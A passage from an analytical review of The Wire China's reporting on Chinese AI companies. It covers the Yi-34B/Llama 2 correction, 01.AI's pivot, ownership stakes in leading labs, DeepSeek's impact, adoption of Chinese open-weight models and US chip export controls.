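A reader of both publications would therefore have known that Chinese labs were short of money and chips but that at least one was close to the frontier. "Underwhelming" fairly described the industry's size but not its best models. Many others made the same mistake as Crane. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that DeepSeek surprised technology firms that had not expected China to be a serious competitor. Lee estimated in November 2026 that China's open-weight models were six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he still thought the US "way ahead"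 on breakthroughs.

### The Yi-34B correction

The profile originally included a paragraph on Yi-34B, an open-weight model that 01.AI released in November 2023. In it, The Wire China said that 01.AI had derived the model from Meta's Llama 2 and had apologized for not disclosing this. The magazine later withdrew both claims and deleted the paragraph.

The two models are related, but more distantly than that. A language model has an architecture, the plan for how its layers fit together, and weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. 01.AI used Llama 2's public architecture for Yi-34B but renamed two components. A developer posting as ehartford on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, pointed this out that November. He thanked 01.AI for an "excellent model" and asked it to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would also run Yi. Richard Lin, 01.AI's open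 source director, acknowledged the mistake and said the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

Some newspapers made this sound like a confession. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* described Yi as "built on" Llama, which could mean that 01.AI had used Meta's architecture or that it had started from Meta's trained weights. Only starting from the weights would make Yi a modified version of Llama 2.

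In its technical paper, *Yi* (2024), 01.AI writes that it based its code on Llama's implementation but trained the models' weights from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. Yi-34B has 60 layers, whereas the Llama 2 models that Meta released have 32, 40 or 80, so 01.AI could not simply have copied their weights.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had explained this in response to a February 2024 New York Times article that said 01.AI had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI pointed out that nearly all modern language models use similar architectures, and that Meta had taken most of Llama 2's refinements from other people's published research. Crane's mistake may have come from the Times article, though the correction doesn't give the source of the error.

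Some Hugging Face users also thought that a model with Llama's structure should carry Llama's license, which limits commercial use by very large companies. A user named JosephusCheung raised the question in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, and 01.AI answered that using Llama's architecture did not make Yi a derivative of Llama.

The magazine's correction is right about the main point but contains a small error. It describes Lin's apology as being about "parameter errors", when Lin was apologizing for two labels. Nothing was wrong with the parameters, which are the model's weights.

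### What became of 01.AI

Crane also missed a large change at 01.AI. He writes that the company develops models like ChatGPT and had not yet launched any apps, but it had launched Wanzhi, an office assistant, the previous May, as Rai reported. It was also selling PopAi, a productivity tool, to customers overseas, and such tools brought in 20 to 30 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*.

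That article is an interview Lee gave on January 7, 12 days before the profile appeared. He said that only technology giants could afford to train the largest models, and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning, which *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) had described only a month earlier. Employees who had worked on 01.AI's largest models were moving to a joint laboratory led by Alibaba, one of 01.AI's main investors. Lee denied a rumor that he had sold the teams. Crane mentions the laboratory, but only as a new partnership. 01.AI's retreat from training larger models would have been the best evidence in the profile that Lee's bet was going badly.

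Lee also said 2024 revenue was more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, which is not much for a company valued at $1 billion. Some of his other statements are hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. Rai wrote in May 2024 that 01.AI had stockpiled Nvidia chips. In January Lee dismissed a rumor that 01.AI had sold chips to Alibaba, saying 01.AI didn't own any. Both can be true only if 01.AI no longer had the stockpile by then or if the chips had belonged to someone else.

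Lee now attributes the change of course to the "DeepSeek moment" of early 2025, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). The dates don't quite fit, because 01.AI had already told the affected teams in mid-December 2024, about five weeks before R1 came out and the rest of the world noticed DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek's price cuts earlier that year may well have influenced him.

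01.AI has since stopped building general-purpose models. It adapts open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and sells software that lets executives search and analyze their companies' scattered data, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Lee calls it "the Palantir of China", after the American data company, and plans to list it in Hong Kong in 2027. It has about 240 employees. Song (2026) reported in *对话李开复* that orders came to about 500 million yuan in 2025 and had reached 1.5 billion for 2026 by June. These figures are for orders rather than revenue, and 01.AI has not yet published annual results.

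About half of 01.AI's business comes from outside China, though Lee has ruled out selling in the United States, where he thinks buyers are wary of Chinese software. *News*, the company's announcements page, includes a joint venture in Kazakhstan and a contract worth more than 150 million yuan with a high-tech zone in the Chinese city of Neijiang. In October 2026, state-backed investors in Hangzhou agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan in 01.AI, and the company agreed to set up its headquarters there, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). The company depends on foreign customers as well as Chinese officials, so its position is more complicated than being "all in" on China.

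### Who owns the leading model companies

WireScreen left 01.AI out of *Built and Owned*, its August 2026 briefing on the five independent companies leading Chinese model development. The table shows the founder and state shares that the briefing reports.

| Company | Founder or controlling group | Traced to government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% |
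| StepFun | Awaiting a new share register | State investors present, share not given |
| MiniMax | 22.7% | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

Tencent has invested in all five, although the evidence for its DeepSeek stake comes from reports about a June 2026 funding round, not from the company's share register. Alibaba has invested in three. Both also build models that compete with those of the companies they fund.

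The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only their Chinese operating companies. Chinese technology groups often have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where foreign venture investors hold their shares, and Chinese filings don't include those holdings. So the 18.1 percent is the government's share of Moonshot's Beijing company, not necessarily of the whole group. The Next Web reported in July that Moonshot had dismantled its offshore arrangement in May, while WireScreen wrote in August that the company was still considering doing so.

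WireScreen found 18 government bodies that hold stakes in Moonshot's Beijing company indirectly, through investment funds and partnerships. None of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body. The National Council for Social Security Fund, the national pension reserve, has the largest stake of the 18, at 7.4 percent. The Shenzhen finance bureau has 2.7 percent, and the smallest stake is 0.1 percent.

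An owner can hold a stake in Moonshot through more than one chain of funds, and its total stake is the sum of its stakes through each chain. In the following example, only the two funds' direct stakes in Moonshot, 11.8 and 4.0 percent, are real. The rest is invented because WireScreen publishes the start and end of Moonshot's chains but not the links between them.

- A pension fund supplies half the money in the fund that owns 11.8 percent of Moonshot. Its stake through that fund is 50% × 11.8% = 5.9%.
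- The pension fund also owns 60 percent of a partnership, which supplies a quarter of the money in the fund that owns 4.0 percent. Its stake through this longer chain is 60% × 25% × 4.0% = 0.6%.

The pension fund's total stake in Moonshot's Beijing company is 6.5 percent. If the company paid out 100 million yuan to its shareholders, about 6.5 million would eventually reach the fund, before fees.

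But the pension reserve might have no say in how Moonshot is run, because the manager of an investment partnership normally votes its shares, not the investors. The Xiamen finance bureau, as an investor in Lee's firm, is in the same position. Adding 18 stakes together also suggests a single owner, though a pension reserve looking for returns and a city trying to attract start-ups may want different things. Without the pension reserve, the total falls to 10.7 percent.

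Voting power can differ from ownership in other ways too. Special voting rights gave MiniMax's founder 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed in January 2026, and his companies held 22.7 percent of the shares after a share sale that July. At DeepSeek, the commercial investors in the June round reportedly accepted shares without votes. A national AI fund with a 0.28 percent stake is the only outside investor that can vote, but it can't outvote Liang.

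Following the registered owners can even lead to the wrong person. WireScreen attributes 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and treats these as personal stakes. But Tencent's founders are the registered owners of some of its Chinese companies, under contracts that pass the profits to the listed group, so the money behind these stakes may be Tencent's.

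The state doesn't need shares to have power over these companies. Crane notes in the Lee profile that Chinese AI companies must get government permission before they launch a new model. This applies to both Moonshot and DeepSeek, however little of DeepSeek the government owns.

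## DeepSeek and the large-model companies

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It matched o1, a similar model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported. By January 27 DeepSeek's iPhone app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Within two weeks The Wire China had published a directory of 52 people in Chinese AI and argued, correctly, that DeepSeek was unlikely to be a one-off, although the directory contained little evidence for this.

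Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million, while some American labs were spending tens or hundreds of millions. It multiplied 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and left out earlier research and trial runs. Caixin Global's *The Sudden Rise of DeepSeek Shakes the Fundamental Logic of AI Investment* (2025) noted that V3 had been out since December 26. Investors could therefore have read the figure a month before the alarm. The Wire China's directory describes the new model as far cheaper than its Western peers but doesn't explain how little the estimate covered.

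### The argument that it was no fluke

Noah Berman compiled the directory for the February 9 issue, according to that week's newsletter, *The Next DeepSeek* (2025). The introduction calls DeepSeek's success "unlikely to prove a fluke", because Chinese AI had grown quickly even as Washington restricted its access to advanced chips and American money. By The Wire China's count, four in five of the 52 people had doctorates, about half had done graduate study in the West, and 16 had worked for Microsoft. Only two were women. Eight of the 22 companies were under some form of US restriction.

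The individual entries mostly agree with these totals, though they mention doctorates for only 39 people, or three in four. The editors' selection is a bigger problem, because about a dozen of the 52 are university professors, who nearly always have doctorates. A list with more founders and fewer professors would have given a lower share. The introduction contrasts the list with the American dropouts Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, but two famous people are a weak comparison, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a doctorate.

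Both women work outside the companies, one as a vice minister of science and the other as a law professor. The list is hand-picked, so it can't establish whether women are that rare at the top of Chinese AI firms.

If Western training explains the strength of Chinese AI, DeepSeek is an exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has a master's degree from Zhejiang University, and his entry lists no foreign study or job at Microsoft. In his 2024 interview with Lily Yu, he said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas.

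The count of restricted companies combines measures with very different effects. Tencent is among the eight only because of the Pentagon's purchasing list. DeepSeek is not among them, but it still couldn't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China since October 2022.

A comparable model from a second Chinese lab would have been better evidence that DeepSeek was not a fluke. Berman's entry for Alibaba comes closest to providing that evidence, as it mentions the company's January 2025 claim that its newest model had beaten DeepSeek's.

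### The companies since then

Liang also owns High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. The Wire China published a data feature on the fund, *Charting High-Flyer's Rise* (2025), two weeks after the directory. By June 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly taking money from outside investors as well.

The directory presents Baidu as a heavy spender that has invested $23.4 billion in AI and has one of China's most popular language models, ERNIE Bot. Seven weeks later, the magazine ran a less flattering cover story, "Baidu's Big Bet", in which Yi Liu asked whether AI, and driverless cars in particular, could revive a company that had lost its old place in the Chinese economy (The Wire China, *Navigating the Future*, 2025). The story opens with the absence of Baidu's founder, Robin Li, from Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders that February, which Liang attended. The guest list is fair evidence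 of a company's political standing but very weak evidence about its technology. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, Campbell (2026) reports that by January 2026 Baidu had reached version 5.0 of ERNIE and was taking its robotaxis abroad, and that Li was arguing that applications mattered more than chips or models alone.

Alibaba has had surprisingly little attention given how widely its Qwen models are used. The Wire China's *Comeback King* (2024) explains that the magazine's cover story on the company, "Can Alibaba Deliver?", was about the logistics business. The directory lists Zhou Jingren, who leads Qwen's development, and repeats the company's figure of 90,000 corporate clients. It omits Lin Junyang, a core technical leader of the project. Lin resigned in March 2026 and Zhou stayed in charge, according to Li's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026)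 in the state-run China Daily.

The Chinese press calls six of the model start-ups "AI tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and Lee's 01.AI. In early 2025 the directory valued Zhipu at $3 billion and MiniMax at slightly more. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had about 25 million chatbot users. The directory lists MiniMax as a maker of AI video, and its app Talkie had 30 million monthly users. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by May their shares had soared. Rachel Cheung, a staff writer, said on The Wire China's podcast that this was partly because investors could buy few other companies of this kind. StepFun was considering a listing too. Baichuan had changed its leadership and strategy in early 2025.

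Moonshot has changed the most. The directory lists its value as $3.3 billion and says its chatbot, Kimi, has 55 million monthly users. Berman returned to the company that September in The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025), after it had released its K2 model. Moonshot had kept its earlier models closed and lost momentum when DeepSeek took off, then began publishing its models as DeepSeek did. Its engineers said K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. That reliance supports the magazine's original forecast much more strongly than the number of people with doctorates does, because it shows how one lab's success can lead to another's when a rival can download its work and build on it.

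Berman's price comparison in that profile is misleading. He writes that Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens and OpenAI $11.25. But AI companies charge separately for the text a customer sends in and the text the model writes, and these figures appear to be the two prices added together. Moonshot then charged $0.60 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million of output, and OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10. The real saving depends on how a customer uses the model. A company that sends in 10 million tokens of documents and gets back 1 million tokens of summaries would pay:

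- Moonshot: 10 × $0.60 + 1 × $2.50 = $8.50
- OpenAI: 10 × $1.25 + 1 × $10 = $22.50

K2 would cost this customer about 38 percent as much, whereas Berman's figures suggest 28 percent. That is still a large saving.

### Why start-ups use Chinese models

By late 2025 some well-known American businesses were choosing Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favored Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap". Cheung opened her November 2025 article for The Wire China with this and similar endorsements, and set out to explain them.

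Her explanation is mainly price and control. Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks them. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, said the prices are low because these companies still mostly serve Chinese customers, who won't pay what OpenAI charges. Many of the models are also open-weight, so a start-up can download one, train it further on its own data for a narrow task, and run it on its choice of servers. Starting from a finished model is far cheaper than training one from scratch.

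Univa, a South Korean company that makes software for processing government documents, said in September 2025 that Qwen had cut its costs by 30 percent. Cheung doesn't report what Univa had used before, so it's hard to know how much it saved because Qwen is Chinese and how much because Qwen is free to download. The example also doesn't fit well with the investor Nathan Benaich's comment, elsewhere in her article, that government work is an area where buyers worry most about Chinese models.

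Alibaba told the magazine that developers had made more than 170,000 models based on Qwen. On Hugging Face, Qwen had been gaining more new derivatives each month than Meta's Llama since the start of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's figure was above 300,000 by August 2026. These counts show that developers like working with Qwen, but they don't measure how many businesses depend on it, because one hobbyist can upload dozens of variants that nobody else runs. The ranking on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models, is a better guide to actual use. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax were all in its top ten, which American models had dominated a year earlier. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and probably care more about price than most companies do.

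Cheung also reported speculation that Cursor, an American coding tool, had built a new product on a Chinese model. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has since acknowledged that one of its top products came from Moonshot's K2.5, according to Fortune (2026). K2.5 appeared only after Cheung's article, so this must be a later product. The acknowledgment makes the original rumor more believable but doesn't confirm it.

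The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation warned of security risks in foreign AI systems and said Chinese models were cutting into American developers' global lead. The department had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 over alleged military ties, which Zhipu denied. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Cheung that support was growing for limiting Chinese models inside the US government, and that limits on businesses could follow.

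Running a model outside China addresses only some of the security risk. It can keep a customer's data off Chinese servers, and in a July 2025 survey up to 82 percent of users said they were open to Chinese models on that condition. But any censorship or political bias from training remains in the model's weights wherever it runs. That should concern a company that uses Qwen to answer questions about Taiwan, though it may not matter to one that uses it to sort invoices.

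### What DeepSeek implied about export controls

In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), an opinion piece in The Wire China, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND argued that computing power would still decide who led in the long run, and that Washington needed smarter chip controls. They disagreed with the many people who saw DeepSeek's success as proof that American controls had failed. Liang had more or less agreed the year before, when he told Yu that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

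V3 was a poor test of the export controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules and could sell it in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's results show how well a lab could do with somewhat weaker chips, not how it would do if the controls cut off its chip supply.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a harder case for supporters of the controls because it came out in July 2026, almost three years after the rules tightened. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for an open-weight model, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). The Wire China reports that it comes close to the frontier on several popular benchmarks.

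However, the record size doesn't prove that Moonshot had plenty of chips. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and the computing needed to train them depends on that active part. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
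|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

K2 was about 50% larger than V3 but took slightly less computing to train. K3 may also have needed much less computing than its size suggests.

Chinese companies may also have got around the rules to use some of the chips behind their models. Personal Learnings lists a cover story by Eliot Chen about Chinese companies renting computing power from American-built cloud services, and another about an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips. Neither story shows where Moonshot got its computing power. But if Chinese companies get a lot of computing power in these ways, K3 is partly evidence of weak enforcement, and is less useful for judging what strict controls would do.

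Labs can also catch up with fewer chips through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Fortune quoted Anthropic's complaint that competitors use this to gain abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader, since it requires a stronger model to copy. Heavy use of it would fit Lee's estimate that China's open-weight models trail the leading American ones by six to 12 months.

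The gap in computing remains very large. In March 2026 Cheung compared the United States and China on six measures in The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock*. The United States led on at least four, according to *Liberation Day, a Year Later* (2026), the newsletter for that issue. The United States had sizable leads in data centers, chips and revenue. China was far ahead in electricity, adding new capacity each year equal to twice Germany's total. The other two measures were the models' capabilities and their popularity with users. The count of four out of six doesn't mean much by itself because the measures depend on one another, and spare electricity is of limited use to a country that can't get enough chips.

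Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had quarterly cloud revenue of more than $86 billion, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together had less than $8 billion. These figures probably overstate the gap in computing, because Chinese prices are lower and the comparison leaves out ByteDance, but planned spending also shows a large gap. On the podcast in May, Cheung said that five American companies had committed $600 billion to capital spending in 2026, an average of $120 billion each. Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year.

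This evidence favors the view that the controls held Chinese companies back, but the American lead they preserved is smaller than such a gap in spending would suggest. The controls account for only part of that gap, because American companies also have far more money. Contrary to their supporters' wishes, the controls also devastated Nvidia's sales in China and drew investment to Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, as Caixin Global's *DeepSeek's Breakout Rewrites U.S.-China AI Race* (2026) reported.

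Investors now seem to hold a similar view. On the day the markets reacted to K3, Nvidia fell only 1.2 percent, according to Fortune (2026). SoftBank, which investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9 percent, and Z.ai fell almost 30 percent. A strong Chinese model no longer made people doubt the demand for chips, but it threatened companies that sell competing models, including Chinese ones.

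Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, thinks the focus on the best model is a mistake. In Brookings' *The race to AGI, the US and China's strategic calm, and more* (2026), he writes that Chinese developers are concentrating instead on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI. Open weights help adoption in a way chip controls can't easily stop. When a company in Seoul or San Francisco downloads Qwen, it runs the model on its own or rented chips, so a chip shortage in China doesn't hold it back.

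But a free download earns Alibaba nothing directly. In China, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent millions on cash giveaways over the 2026 Lunar New Year to get people to try their AI products, until the market regulator warned them. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its top Qwen models since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The start-ups Cheung wrote about can still download Alibaba's other models, but they have to pay for its best ones.
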